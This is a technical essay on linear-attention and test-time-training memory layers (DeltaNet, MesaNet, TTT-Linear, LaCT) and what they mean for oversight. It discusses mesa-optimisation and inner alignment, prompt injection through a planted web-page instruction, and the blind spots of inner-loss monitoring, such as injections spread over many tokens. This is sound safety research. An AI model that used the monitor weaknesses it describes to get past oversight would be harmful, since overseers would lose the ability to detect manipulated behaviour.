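The delta rule edits one association at a time. When a conversation moves to a new subject, it has no quick way to clear out the old one. Yang and colleagues therefore add a gate α between 0 and 1:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − ηₜkₜkₜᵀ) + ηₜvₜkₜᵀ

This method is called Gated DeltaNet. Setting α near 0 wipes the memory, and setting it near 1 recovers the ordinary delta rule. If α always stays below a fixed limit less than 1, it also provides the missing bound, by the same argument as for decaying sums.

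Yang and colleagues compared the rules by hiding a fact in texts of different lengths and testing whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could retrieve it. On the easiest version, finding a pass-key in 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2, which forgets only by decay, 30.4%. When the target was a number in a 4,000-token text, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%. At 8,000 tokens, even Gated DeltaNet scored only 29.6% on that task. Under any of these rules, then, a fact may already be lost from the memory when an investigator looks for it, and the rule affects which facts are lost first.

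The Chinese company Moonshot AI refined the gate in its Kimi models. Its variant, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), gives every dimension of the key its own decay rate, and it becomes Gated DeltaNet when all the rates are equal. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the equations. The finer control seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

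The expansion into one term per token still holds. Each shrink factor now also includes the decay, so an investigator needs the gates as well as the keys and step sizes.

### MesaNet solves the whole problem

A delta-rule layer takes one step to fit the newest pair, which can make its output less accurate for older pairs whose keys overlap with the new one. In the earlier example, A had key (1, 0) and value 1, B had key (0.6, 0.8) and value 3, and the plain sum returned 2.8 for A's key instead of 1. The delta rule with η = 1 fits B exactly but does only slightly better on A, returning 2.44. The memory S = (1, 3) returns the correct value for both keys, since 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3 for B and the first entry gives 1 for A.

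Von Oswald and colleagues designed MesaNet to find that memory. Its inner loss covers every pair so far, and the layer minimises it completely instead of taking one step. Leaving out the gates, the loss is

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Skᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(SΛSᵀ)

The second part, a ridge term, penalises large entries in S and keeps the solution unique. This is ordinary regression, and its solution has been known for two centuries:

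S = G(H + Λ)⁻¹, where G = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ

The layer stores two running sums, G and H, rather than S itself. G is the memory of plain linear attention, and H is a matrix that records which directions the keys have covered. For each query q, the layer solves a system of linear equations to get (H + Λ)⁻¹q and multiplies the result by G.

A token can therefore again be removed by subtraction. The paper doesn't say this, but it follows from the form of the two sums. For the one-number tokens A and B with Λ = 1, G = 1 + 3 = 4 and H = 1 + 1 = 2, so the layer returns 4/(2 + 1) = 4/3 for a query of 1. Subtracting A from both sums leaves G = 3 and H = 1, and the layer returns 3/2 = 1.5, as it would have if A had never arrived. The order of the tokens doesn't matter either.

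MesaNet is therefore easier to edit than DeltaNet, even though it solves for the optimum exactly and DeltaNet takes a single gradient step. This is because MesaNet keeps a summary of the data and computes the answer only when needed, whereas DeltaNet stores a partly optimised answer that depends on the order of its updates. MesaNet can use a summary because a squared error with a linear memory depends on the data only through G and H. A nonlinear network used as a memory generally has no such short summary.

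Attribution is almost as simple. Von Oswald and colleagues write the output as a sum with one term per token, in which the solved vector q* = (H + Λ)⁻¹q replaces the query. In the example q* is 1/3, so A contributes 1/3 and B contributes 1. But q* depends on all the keys, so removing A raises q* to 1/2 and B's term from 1 to 1.5. The denominator in the original linear attention also makes each token's term depend on the other tokens' keys.

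The working version of MesaNet also has gates that shrink both sums over time, which brings back the complications of decay. Subtraction also still fails across layers.

A single surprising token also changes an established entry much less in MesaNet than in DeltaNet, so an isolated hostile sentence would have less effect. Suppose the text contains A a hundred times and then B once. DeltaNet with η = 0.5 holds almost exactly 1 before B arrives and 2 afterwards. MesaNet with a ridge of 1 and no decay goes from 100/101 ≈ 0.99 to 103/102 ≈ 1.01, because B is one observation among 101. If the ridge is small, though, MesaNet stores the first token in an unused direction almost in full. Von Oswald and colleagues count this one-shot storage as an advantage over DeltaNet, which usually needs several repetitions to reduce its error.

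They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and compared MesaNet with other layers in the same architecture. They used the same data in the same order for every model and tuned each model's learning rate separately. The results below are for the largest models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The recall score is the average accuracy on six tasks that require finding information in the text.

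| Layer | Average perplexity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 40.46% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 39.54% |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 41.79% |
| Attention limited to the last 1,024 tokens | 13.97 | 40.84% |
| Full attention | about the same as MesaNet | 52.27% |

MesaNet beat the other purely recurrent layers on both measures, but by small margins, and full attention remained far ahead on recall. Von Oswald and colleagues also found a pattern that the averages don't show: most of the recurrent models predicted early tokens better than the transformer did and later tokens worse. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, 16 times the training length, DeltaNet and Mamba-2 failed badly, while MesaNet did about as well as Gated DeltaNet. Evaluators who test mainly on short prompts could miss these weaknesses.

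MesaNet's exact solution takes more computation than DeltaNet's single gradient step. MesaNet solves its equations iteratively with conjugate gradients, and the main experiments used 30 iterations for every query. With zero iterations, the layer reduces to gated linear attention. Letting the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about nine iterations with no loss in performance, but using fewer iterations for every query hurt predictions late in the text. An investigator who replays a MesaNet has to use the same stopping rule, or small differences in one layer's output will change the memories in the layers above.

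Each layer runs several memories, called heads, side by side. Von Oswald and colleagues found that in every layer, one or two heads had equations that became harder to solve as the text grew. These heads often forgot almost nothing. If this holds in larger models, an overseer checking what a model has retained from the start of a long document could read these heads first.

Mesa-optimisation is the idea that training can produce a model that itself optimises for something. The MesaNet paper relates its layer to this idea because outer training shapes the problem that each layer solves.

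### Which models use these layers

Delta-rule memories have moved from research papers into some of the largest open-weight models in about a year. vLLM (2025), which makes software for running language models, described Qwen3-Next in September 2025 as a mixture of Gated DeltaNet and full attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released the same year, has 20 KDA layers and seven attention layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

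Alibaba then made the design standard in its main Qwen models. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the Qwen models from 3.5 to 3.8 all combine Gated DeltaNet with attention, as does an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes the largest Qwen3.5 as a four-layer group repeated 15 times, with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer in each group.

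Moonshot scaled up KDA in the same way with K3, which it announced as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and offers through its apps and a paid API (Kimi, 2026). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear. He reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, keeps all the KDA layers and changes only the attention layers. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, he describes a KDA hybrid from another developer.

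Additive layers are also in use. A list in mutichung's personal notes includes MiniMax-M1, which uses linear attention with decay, and IBM's Granite 4.0.

| Model | Memory update | Recurrent and attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | decaying sum | 7 to 1 |
| Qwen3-Next (September 2025) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| Granite 4.0 (October 2025) | decaying sum (Mamba-2) | 9 to 1 |
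| Kimi Linear (2025) | KDA | 20 and 7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters (February 2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 45 and 15 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | KDA | 69 and 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | KDA | 34 and 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | KDA | 69 and 24 |

All of these models are hybrids, so an overseer can still examine the KV cache in their attention layers, although most of its entries also reflect the output of recurrent layers below.

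*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) shows that the Gated DeltaNet and KDA layers in Qwen and Kimi models keep a short convolution window alongside the memory. The convolution mixes each token's input with those of the few tokens before it, and only then does the layer write to memory. Deleting a token therefore changes the keys and values of the next few tokens even in the lowest layer, so the exact removal described above requires recomputing those tokens. A saved copy of the memory is also incomplete without the window. The same paper rebuilds a layer's memory by predicting the inputs for each token and running them through the layer's update rule, much as an investigator would in a replay.

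When many requests begin with the same text, operators also cache the result of processing it. They can cut a KV cache off at any token, but they can't rewind a recurrent memory to an arbitrary token, so they need to save snapshots of it at chosen points. Kimi wrote new software for this and reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from its cache. Production systems thus already load saved memories at the start of a request. The reset test still works as long as the memory comes only from the shared text and the operator keeps that text in the log.

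The production models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use TTT layers if the term covers every memory that takes a gradient step on a prediction error. No developer appears to have announced a production model that uses the TTT layers of Sun and colleagues or a nonlinear network as its memory. Companies that sell closed models often don't publish their layer designs, so outsiders can't rule out that such a model exists.

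The gap has practical causes. *Test-Time Training Done Right* reports that many earlier TTT layers use less than 5% of a GPU's computing capacity because they update the memory in very small batches. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds that such layers don't fit the architecture of existing models and that their inner losses are poorly matched to language modelling. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* presents Titans, the best-known design with a nonlinear memory, as a research architecture.

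## TTT-Linear: an inner loss set by outer training

TTT-Linear, the simpler of the two layers that Sun and colleagues introduced, closely resembles DeltaNet. Both store a matrix and correct it with gradient steps on a squared error. The two would be equivalent if TTT-Linear updated its memory after every token and had no normalisation step or shortcut around the matrix.

The bigger difference is where the inner loss comes from. Sun and colleagues consider this loss arguably the most important part of the design, and they leave much of it to outer training. A TTT-Linear layer therefore runs an optimiser on targets that no person wrote down. This sounds very similar to a problem that AI safety researchers described in 2019.

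### How the layer processes a token

Earlier test-time training systems used hand-designed inner tasks, such as restoring the hidden parts of an image. Their designers hoped that practice on this task would also improve the model at its real task, such as recognising objects. In a 2023 precursor to the language-model paper, Sun and colleagues call two tasks "aligned" when improvement on one carries over to the other, a much narrower meaning than the word has in AI safety. Finding aligned tasks had taken ingenuity and trial and error, so they proposed learning the inner task from data instead.

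The language-model version starts from a simple task, in which the layer corrupts a token's vector x and trains the memory to restore it. Sun and colleagues then replace the corruption with a learned matrix θ_K. Some of the information in x may not be worth remembering, so a second learned matrix, θ_V, selects what the memory has to reproduce. This gives the inner loss

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

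where f is a small model and its weights W are the memory. In the terms used so far, θ_K x is the key and θ_V x is the value. The key has fewer dimensions than x, so the layer can't feed x itself into the memory when it needs an output. A third matrix, θ_Q, produces a query of the right size, and the output is f(θ_Q x; W).

The step size also depends on the token:

η(x) = η_base · σ(θ_lr · x)

Here θ_lr is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. TTT-Linear sets η_base to 1, so the step size is 0.5 when θ_lr · x is 0. When θ_lr · x is −4, the step size falls to about 0.02 and the layer writes almost nothing. Sun and colleagues note that η(x) can be seen as a gate on the gradient.

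For each token, the layer computes a key, value, query and step size, takes one gradient step on the inner loss, and uses the query to read from the updated memory.

### Who decides what

| Decided by | What it covers | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The designers | the squared error, the form of f, the number of gradient steps, the batch size, η_base | when they design a new model |
| Outer training | θ_K, θ_V, θ_Q, θ_lr and the starting memory W₀ | until deployment |
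| The text | keys, values, queries, the step size η(x) and the memory W | with every token |

In deployment, the gradient step changes only W. The matrices that define the loss stay fixed after outer training, and each layer's loss involves only that layer's input and memory. An auditor can therefore write down the exact loss before deployment, and it will still be correct after a million tokens.

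However, the loss is fixed only as a function of x. In every layer but the lowest, x already contains information about earlier text, so the word "code" can have different targets in a document about safes and a document about software, even though θ_V is the same.

Outer training adjusts the θs to improve next-token prediction, so it doesn't reward a low inner loss either. It calculates how a small change in θ_K, for example, would alter the gradient step, then the memory, and finally the prediction. If θ_V turned every token into a target of zero, a linear memory filled with zeros would have a perfect inner loss but store nothing. Outer training avoids this solution because it would make the model predict badly. A low inner loss is therefore poor evidence that a memory works well. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports that more inner steps lowered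 the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks.

### When the layer is linear attention

The proof that linear attention is a special case of TTT shows which part of the design makes the writes depend on one another. Sun and colleagues' Theorem 1 has four conditions: the memory is linear, so f(k) = Wk; it starts at W₀ = 0; the step size is 1/2; and the layer uses *batch gradient descent*, which here means that it computes every gradient at W₀, however much text it has already processed.

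For a token with key k and value v, the gradient of ‖Wk − v‖² is

2(Wk − v)kᵀ

At W = 0 this is −2vkᵀ. Subtracting half of it adds vkᵀ to the memory, so after t tokens

Wₜ = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over all tokens j up to t. Multiplying this matrix by the query q gives Σⱼ (kⱼ·q) vⱼ, which is the output of linear attention.

The step size of 1/2 only cancels the 2 in the gradient, and starting from W₀ = 0 removes the term W₀k. With any other W₀, each write would be (v − W₀k)kᵀ, which still depends only on its own token because W₀ is the same for every text. The writes are independent of each other because the inner loop uses batch gradient descent. They would still be independent if f were a nonlinear network, but the read-out would no longer split into one term per token.

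*Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that the inner-product loss from the MesaNet paper's derivation also turns a linear TTT layer into linear attention. With that loss, the gradient does not depend on the weights at which the layer computes it.

The equivalence also holds in experiments. In Sun and colleagues' 125-million-parameter language models, linear attention and its TTT counterpart both reached a perplexity of 15.23. In their 2023 precursor, which tested recognising objects in images, the TTT version was right 72.8% of the time and the matching form of linear attention 73.0%.

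Sun and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a "TTT layer" becomes ordinary softmax attention if the small model f is replaced with a classical statistical method that keeps all the data and returns a weighted average of it. This layer takes no gradient step, and its memory is the KV cache. If test-time training includes even this, an overseer can't tell from the name alone what to expect.

### How batches make writes depend on each other

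Batch gradient descent performs poorly in language models because the memory never gets more than one effective step away from W₀. Computing each gradient at the newest memory, as DeltaNet does, allows many successive steps, but a simple implementation must finish one token's update before starting the next. TTT-Linear compromises by computing all the gradients in each 16-token mini-batch at the memory left by the previous mini-batch.

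Tokens A and B from the earlier examples show the effect. Both have key 1, but A has value 1 and B has value 3. The linear memory starts at zero, and η is 0.25, which is equivalent to the step of 0.5 in the DeltaNet example because this loss lacks the factor of ½.

If A and B are in the same mini-batch, A writes 0.5 and B writes 1.5, and the memory ends at 2. Their order doesn't matter, and an engineer can remove A by subtracting 0.5. If A is the last token of one mini-batch and B is the first of the next, B's gradient is computed on a memory that already includes A's write. B writes 1.25 and the memory ends at 1.75, as in DeltaNet. Subtracting A's 0.5 now leaves 1.25, but without A the memory would have held 1.5.

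The batch size determines how far the layer departs from a plain sum. All writes are independent when the whole text is one batch, but each can depend on every earlier write when batches contain a single token. If a text of 2,048 tokens is split into 128 batches of 16, a write can depend on earlier batches but not on other tokens in its own batch.

Within a mini-batch, though, the layer loses the self-correction that keeps DeltaNet's memory small. Suppose a linear memory holds zero, and a mini-batch contains 16 copies of token B, whose target is 3. Each copy writes 1.5, because its gradient is computed without the other copies' writes, so the memory reaches 24. Another mini-batch of the same tokens would take it to −144. A delta-rule memory with the equivalent step would settle just below 3. Repetitive text is therefore worth including in any test of bounded change for a layer that works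 in batches. The complete TTT-Linear layer has some protection, since outer training can learn smaller steps and the normalisation limits the output.

Batches also create a small problem for replay. When a TTT layer processes a prompt, it uses what Sun and colleagues call the dual form, which computes the outputs for a mini-batch without constructing the memory after each token. This made training more than five times faster on their hardware. When the model generates text, it produces one token at a time, so the layer updates the memory explicitly. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they perform calculations in a different order, which changes the rounding. An investigator who replays a whole conversation as one long prompt may therefore get slightly different memories for the parts the model generated.

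### What the departures from a sum achieve

Sun and colleagues started from the version equivalent to linear attention and added one feature at a time. The perplexities below are for models with 125 million parameters. The last column follows from where each version computes its gradients.

| Version | Perplexity | Writes depend on earlier writes in the layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to linear attention | 15.23 | no |
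| + learned starting memory W₀ | 15.27 | no |
| + layer normalisation and residual connection | 14.05 | no |
| + mini-batches of 16 tokens | 12.35 | yes |
| + learned step size | 11.99 | yes |
| + surrounding architecture from Mamba | 11.09 | yes |

Switching to mini-batches, which also makes exact removal harder, gave the largest single improvement, lowering perplexity by 1.70. This was about half of the total gain before the Mamba architecture was introduced. At least in these small models, dependence between writes improved performance substantially. Smaller batches lowered perplexity further, and the researchers chose a batch size of 16 as a compromise with speed.

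But normalisation and the residual connection lowered perplexity by 1.22 while each write still depended only on its own token. The learned step size also depends only on the token, and could be added to a layer with independent writes. So could the Mamba architecture, which includes short convolutions that mix neighbouring tokens before they reach the memory. The ablation has no row that combines all of these with a single batch. Since each figure depends on which features were added before it, the 1.70 may overstate or understate how much higher an additive layer's perplexity would be if it had every other improvement.

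The models in this paper had at most 1.3 billion parameters. At that scale, TTT-Linear performed about as well as Mamba on texts of 2,000 tokens and better on texts of 8,000.

### What normalisation changes for an overseer

The complete TTT-Linear layer uses

f(k) = k + LN(Wk)

LN stands for layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard average and spread. The added k is the residual connection, which carries the input around the matrix so that W only has to supply the difference between the key and the value. Sun and colleagues included both for stability. They don't discuss oversight, but the formula has several consequences for it.

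The memory can't make the layer's output arbitrarily large, because normalisation brings Wq back to a standard size before the layer adds the query, however big W becomes. A hostile input can still change what the layer returns, but not by making the memory's part of the output much larger.

Doubling the memory matrix W leaves LN(Wk) unchanged and halves the gradient, so writes tend to get smaller as W grows. Because rescaling W doesn't change the inner loss, the gradient is at right angles to W, and a step in that direction can only increase W's norm. W therefore never shrinks from one mini-batch to the next, apart from the effects of rounding and a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Turning W by the same angle usually takes a larger write later in the text, so an evaluator who tests whether an injected instruction has a lasting effect should try it at several positions.

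The exception to this pattern is when the memory returns almost zero for a key. Normalisation then scales that tiny vector up to standard size and magnifies the gradient too, so a single token can cause a very large write. This probably also explains why Sun and colleagues found that the later versions couldn't train stably without learning W₀, even though learning it raised perplexity slightly in the ablation. A memory that starts at zero returns zero for every key, which is the worst case for normalisation.

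With the delta rule, logged keys and step sizes are enough to work out how much of each write survives. Normalisation also removes this property in TTT-Linear, because it makes the gradient nonlinear in W, so how much of an earlier write survives depends on everything else in the memory.

The final memory is still W₀ plus the logged writes. This corresponds to the top row of the DeltaNet table, which recorded the write made when each token arrived. To find what the memory would hold without a given token, the investigator has to rerun the updates from that token's mini-batch onwards with that token's step size set to zero. This takes little compute for a single layer with logged keys and values, but a whole model needs a full replay from that point, as does every other stacked design.

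A faster approximation should also be possible. Outer training already calculates how each write affects later predictions, so an investigator could use the same software to estimate how slightly reducing each token's step size would change the probability of a particular response. One backward pass would give an estimate for every token. These estimates would hold only for small changes, and removing a token completely could have a different effect.

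### Is the layer an optimiser that nobody chose?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches through a set of possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Ordinary training is an optimiser because it searches for weights with a low loss. They ask what would happen if training produced a model that was also an optimiser. They call such a model a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

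Developers specify the training loss but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger distinguished outer alignment, the problem of making the training loss match what people want, from inner alignment, the problem of making the model's actual objective match the training loss.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a model trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes, where all the doors happen to be red. The model may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and both lead to the same behaviour in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a model that learned to look for red things will skilfully find its way to the red objects instead of the doors.

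One could argue that TTT-Linear has this problem by design. During every conversation, the layer runs gradient descent, which is an optimiser, on targets set by outer training. The model therefore contains an optimiser whose objective no person specified.

Researchers have used the same vocabulary for ordinary transformers. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained models to predict artificial sequences, such as the states of a system that follows a fixed linear rule. After training, a single linear attention layer carried out almost exactly one step of gradient descent on the loss

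½ Σⱼ ‖sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ‖²

where sⱼ is the state at step j and Φ is an estimate of the rule. Nobody had programmed the layer to do this. Deeper models, including ones with softmax attention and seven layers, behaved much like several steps of a related algorithm. Their early layers combined neighbouring states into pairs of inputs and targets, which amounts to building a small training set from the context.

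von Oswald and colleagues call this mechanism a mesa-optimiser to emphasise that the model acquired it through training. They limit their conclusions to the settings they studied, which leaves open whether large language models do anything similar.

Hubinger and colleagues' first worry is *unintended* optimisation, in which a model ends up with a powerful search procedure that its programmers didn't intend. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers had to look for the optimiser by training probes on internal vectors and comparing the model's errors with those of known algorithms. By contrast, TTT-Linear's designers wrote the optimiser into the code, so an overseer knows which matrix it changes, which loss it reduces and how many steps it takes.

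A TTT layer fits well with what Hubinger and colleagues call "hard-coded optimization", in which training supplies an objective but the programmers supply the algorithm that optimises it. They suggest that such a component might reduce the pressure for the model to learn an optimiser of its own, since it already has one.

The 2023 paper offers some indirect support. von Oswald and colleagues built a layer that solves a least-squares problem exactly, the predecessor of MesaNet, and placed it after one layer of ordinary attention. This two-layer model predicted the artificial sequences better than seven-layer transformers. The built-in optimiser evidently made many learned layers unnecessary for this task. This doesn't show that a large language model with TTT layers would contain less hidden optimisation elsewhere, which the paper doesn't test.

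Another consideration from Hubinger and colleagues points the opposite way. They expect a model to run a complicated search more easily if it can save and recall intermediate results, and they give recurrent networks as a simple example. But a linear attention layer also saves and recalls results, so this concern applies to additive memories too.

### Does the definition fit?

TTT-Linear probably counts as containing an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches among possible matrices and represents its loss explicitly. The search is very limited, however, since it takes only one step per mini-batch.

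Theorem 1 makes this classification awkward. Suppose one program adds vkᵀ to a matrix for each token, and another defines a squared error, differentiates it at zero and subtracts half the result. Both produce the same memory and output for every text, and get identical results on attribution, removal, bounded change, readability and reset. Only the second has an explicit loss. Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so they could consistently classify the two programs differently. But an overseer choosing between them has no reason to prefer either.

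It may be more useful to ask whether the search could be used for a different objective. A general optimiser can reduce any loss it receives, whereas a program that only computes vkᵀ has one formula built in. A basic implementation of TTT-Linear lies between the two. An engineer can replace its squared error with another loss by changing one line of code, but the running model can only influence the numbers that enter the formula, through the vectors from lower layers.

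The content of the objective matters at least as much. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and procedures generalise to the real world. The inner loss of TTT-Linear measures how well a matrix W turns one vector into another. The inner loop can change only W, and it doesn't predict the results of actions or choose among them. A layer that became much better at reducing this loss would store associations more accurately but would not start making plans.

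Part of the inner alignment problem remains. Outer training selects θ_K, θ_V and θ_lr because they help with prediction on the training texts, and they may work badly on other texts. If important numbers in the training data always follow the word "code", the layer could learn to take large steps after that word and very small ones elsewhere. It could then fail to store a number that follows "PIN". As with the red doors, a rule that worked in training leads to the wrong result in new circumstances. Additive layers can fail in the same way because outer training also sets their keys, values and gates.

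### What a fixed loss leaves open

An overseer can know the formula for the loss without knowing what the targets mean. In the plain linear version, an engineer could rotate all the targets, rotate W₀ to match, and reverse the rotation in the next part of the network, and the model would still produce the same text. The keys and queries of linear attention can also be rotated without changing the model's text. To learn what the memory is supposed to reproduce, an auditor needs probes or readout methods like those researchers have tested on Mamba, adapted to this layer.

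The model's behaviour can also vary while the loss stays fixed. If a text repeatedly pairs a key of 1 with the value 1, a linear memory then returns about 1 for that key, and if the text pairs it with 3 instead, the memory returns about 3. The loss has the same formula and falls in both cases, but the layers above receive different inputs and may produce different responses.

The same applies to a planted instruction. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger, the layer converts the words into keys and values and reduces the inner loss by storing them accurately, as it would for a weather report. Whether the assistant obeys depends on how the rest of the model uses the stored content, which the inner loss does not measure. Evaluators who certified the loss before deployment would know how the memory changes but not what it will contain after a particular page.

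The loss could still help with monitoring. The layer has to compare its prediction with the target for every token anyway, so an operator could record the error at little extra cost. In the plain linear version, the size of a write is exactly

2η · ‖Wk − v‖ · ‖k‖

A token can't move the memory far unless its step size, its error or its key is large, and an operator could log all three. In the complete layer, the operator would also need to log the amplification from normalisation, or simply the size of the write.

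Such a log would probably contain many false alarms, because an unfamiliar name or a change of subject can also cause a large error. It could miss an instruction that an attacker spread over hundreds of tokens, because each token would make only a small change.

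## LaCT and ViTTT: results when the inner loss is reversed

Logging a layer's inner loss is useful only if the loss reflects what the layer does. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) casts doubt on whether it does in two newer designs, LaCT and ViTTT. The researchers trained models whose inner loops raised the inner loss instead of lowering it, and these models worked about as well as the originals. They conclude that such layers don't memorise pairs of keys and values but are a form of linear attention.

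That would help an overseer, because an engineer can attribute and remove each token's contribution exactly within one layer of linear attention. The mathematics supports this for some simplified versions of LaCT but not for the original.

### The two layers

LaCT (Large Chunk Test-Time Training) is the design that *Test-Time Training Done Right* introduced to make better use of GPUs. It updates its memory once per chunk of at least 2,048 tokens, whereas TTT-Linear does so every 16 tokens. The memory is a small network with three matrices:

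f(x) = W [SiLU(U₁x) ∘ (U₂x)]

The symbol ∘ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. U₁ and U₂ are the hidden layers, and W is the last layer. The inner loss is −f(k)·v. The MesaNet paper derives linear attention from the same kind of loss.

In LaCT's language models, the tokens in a chunk read from the memory as it was after the previous chunk, and the layer then writes the whole chunk to memory at once. To cover recent text, the layer also runs ordinary attention over a sliding window one chunk long and adds the result to the memory's output.

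To write a chunk to memory, the layer adds up the gradients of all its tokens, each scaled by its own step size, and then adds a fraction of the total from earlier chunks (momentum). An algorithm called Muon then orthogonalises the result, keeping the matrix's main directions but giving each a strength of about 1. The layer subtracts this matrix from the weights and then rescales the weights to a fixed length.

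Muon makes it hard to say what a single token contributed. If the memory is a single number, Muon keeps only the sign of the total. Suppose tokens A and B are in the same chunk, both with key 1, and with values 1 and 3. A plain sum would add 4 to the memory, or 3 without A. With Muon, the write is 1 in both cases, so removing A changes nothing. But if B's value were −0.5, removing A would change the write from 1 to −1.

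With momentum, part of a write reaches the memory later. *Universal Test-Time Training* notes that the running code keeps momentum buffers alongside the matrices. An auditor who copies only the matrices will miss content that has not yet reached them.

ViTTT is an image model from *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) that uses small patches of the image as tokens. Most of its memories have the form (Wx) ∘ SiLU(Ux), but one in each layer is a small convolution that combines each patch with its neighbours. ViTTT also uses the loss −f(k)·v, but it takes only one gradient step, with a step size of 1, for the whole image.

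This is batch gradient descent, so each patch's contribution to the total doesn't depend on the other patches. In an early version of the model, Han and colleagues instead split the image into two, three or four batches, and accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.6%, 78.3% and 78.1% respectively. Sun and colleagues had found that smaller batches helped with text. Han and colleagues suggest that processing batches in sequence imposes an order that suits language but not images. For images, then, keeping the contributions independent doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

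### What happened when the researchers changed the inner loop

Liu, Elflein and colleagues used a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, a smaller LaCT model that draws a scene from a new camera position, and a ViTTT image classifier. In their simplest experiment, they ran additional gradient steps in the inner loop of the trained LaCT models. The inner loss usually fell, but both the text predictions and the images got steadily worse.

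More optimisation isn't necessarily harmful. Outer training had tuned the rest of each model for a fixed number of steps, and Liu, Elflein and colleagues attribute the decline to using a different number. When Han and colleagues trained models with two or three passes from the beginning, accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9% to 79.1% and 79.2%, though training became unstable with four. Still, an operator can't assume that a memory with a lower inner loss is working better.

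The researchers trained new models for the next two experiments. One set used gradient ascent, which changes the memory in the direction that increases the inner loss. The other set read from the memory with each token's key instead of its query. A higher PSNR means that a generated image matches the real one more closely.

| | Language: perplexity | New views: PSNR | Image classification: accuracy |
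|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key instead of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The result for gradient ascent is less surprising given that outer training learns the matrix that produces the values, and so can flip their sign. With the loss −f(k)·v, gradient ascent with a value v makes exactly the same write as gradient descent with −v. For example, in a plain memory that holds one number, descent with a value of 3 adds 3, and so does ascent with a value of −3.

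In ViTTT, the values are used only to write to the memory, so every ascent model has an equivalent descent model with the sign of the values flipped. The gap between 79.34% and 79.61% should therefore be due to chance differences between training runs. The language model is a less clear case because its window attention uses the same values, so outer training has to put the minus sign somewhere else. But its gap of 0.24 in perplexity is probably also mostly chance. Because the paper gives a single figure for each setting, these gaps help in judging its other small differences.

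Reversing the inner loss doesn't work with a squared error. For the delta rule with η = 0.5 and a key of length 1, each descent step halves the error, while each ascent step would multiply it by 1.5. Ten ascent steps on the same token would make the error about 58 times larger. Liu, Elflein and colleagues tested only layers with the loss −f(k)·v, so the result doesn't apply to DeltaNet or TTT-Linear.

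The LaCT language model's memory layer may still perform a kind of lookup, although the paper treats the experiment with keys as evidence that it doesn't. In ordinary attention, using a token's own key as its query would mostly retrieve that token's own value. The LaCT layer reads from memory before it writes the token's chunk, so that value isn't there yet, but the read can still retrieve what earlier tokens with similar keys stored. For example, if the word "code" appears again 5,000 tokens later, its key may well match the earlier one.

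The window attention may also hide the effect of changes to the memory, because it gives the language model direct access to the most recent 2,048 tokens. If those tokens are enough for most next-word predictions, a change in how the model reads its memory would barely affect perplexity. Testing whether the model can retrieve a particular fact from a long text would be more informative, but Liu, Elflein and colleagues report only perplexity for language. This objection doesn't apply to ViTTT, which has no attention.

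Their remaining evidence is plots from a trained view-synthesis model, where queries and keys form separate clusters. They argue that a network trained on keys can't give reliable answers to queries that look so different. This doesn't follow for a linear memory, since doubling every query and halving every key would move the clusters apart but leave every product q·k unchanged. The argument is stronger for a nonlinear memory like LaCT's, but the paper has no matching plot for ordinary attention, so readers can't tell how unusual the separation is.

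### Why the inner loss is a poor alarm

Suppose two ViTTT models are exact mirror images, one using gradient descent and the other gradient ascent. They give the same answer for every image, even though the inner loop lowers the inner loss in one and raises it in the other. An alarm that treated a rising inner loss as a fault would go off constantly for the ascent model and hardly ever for the descent model.

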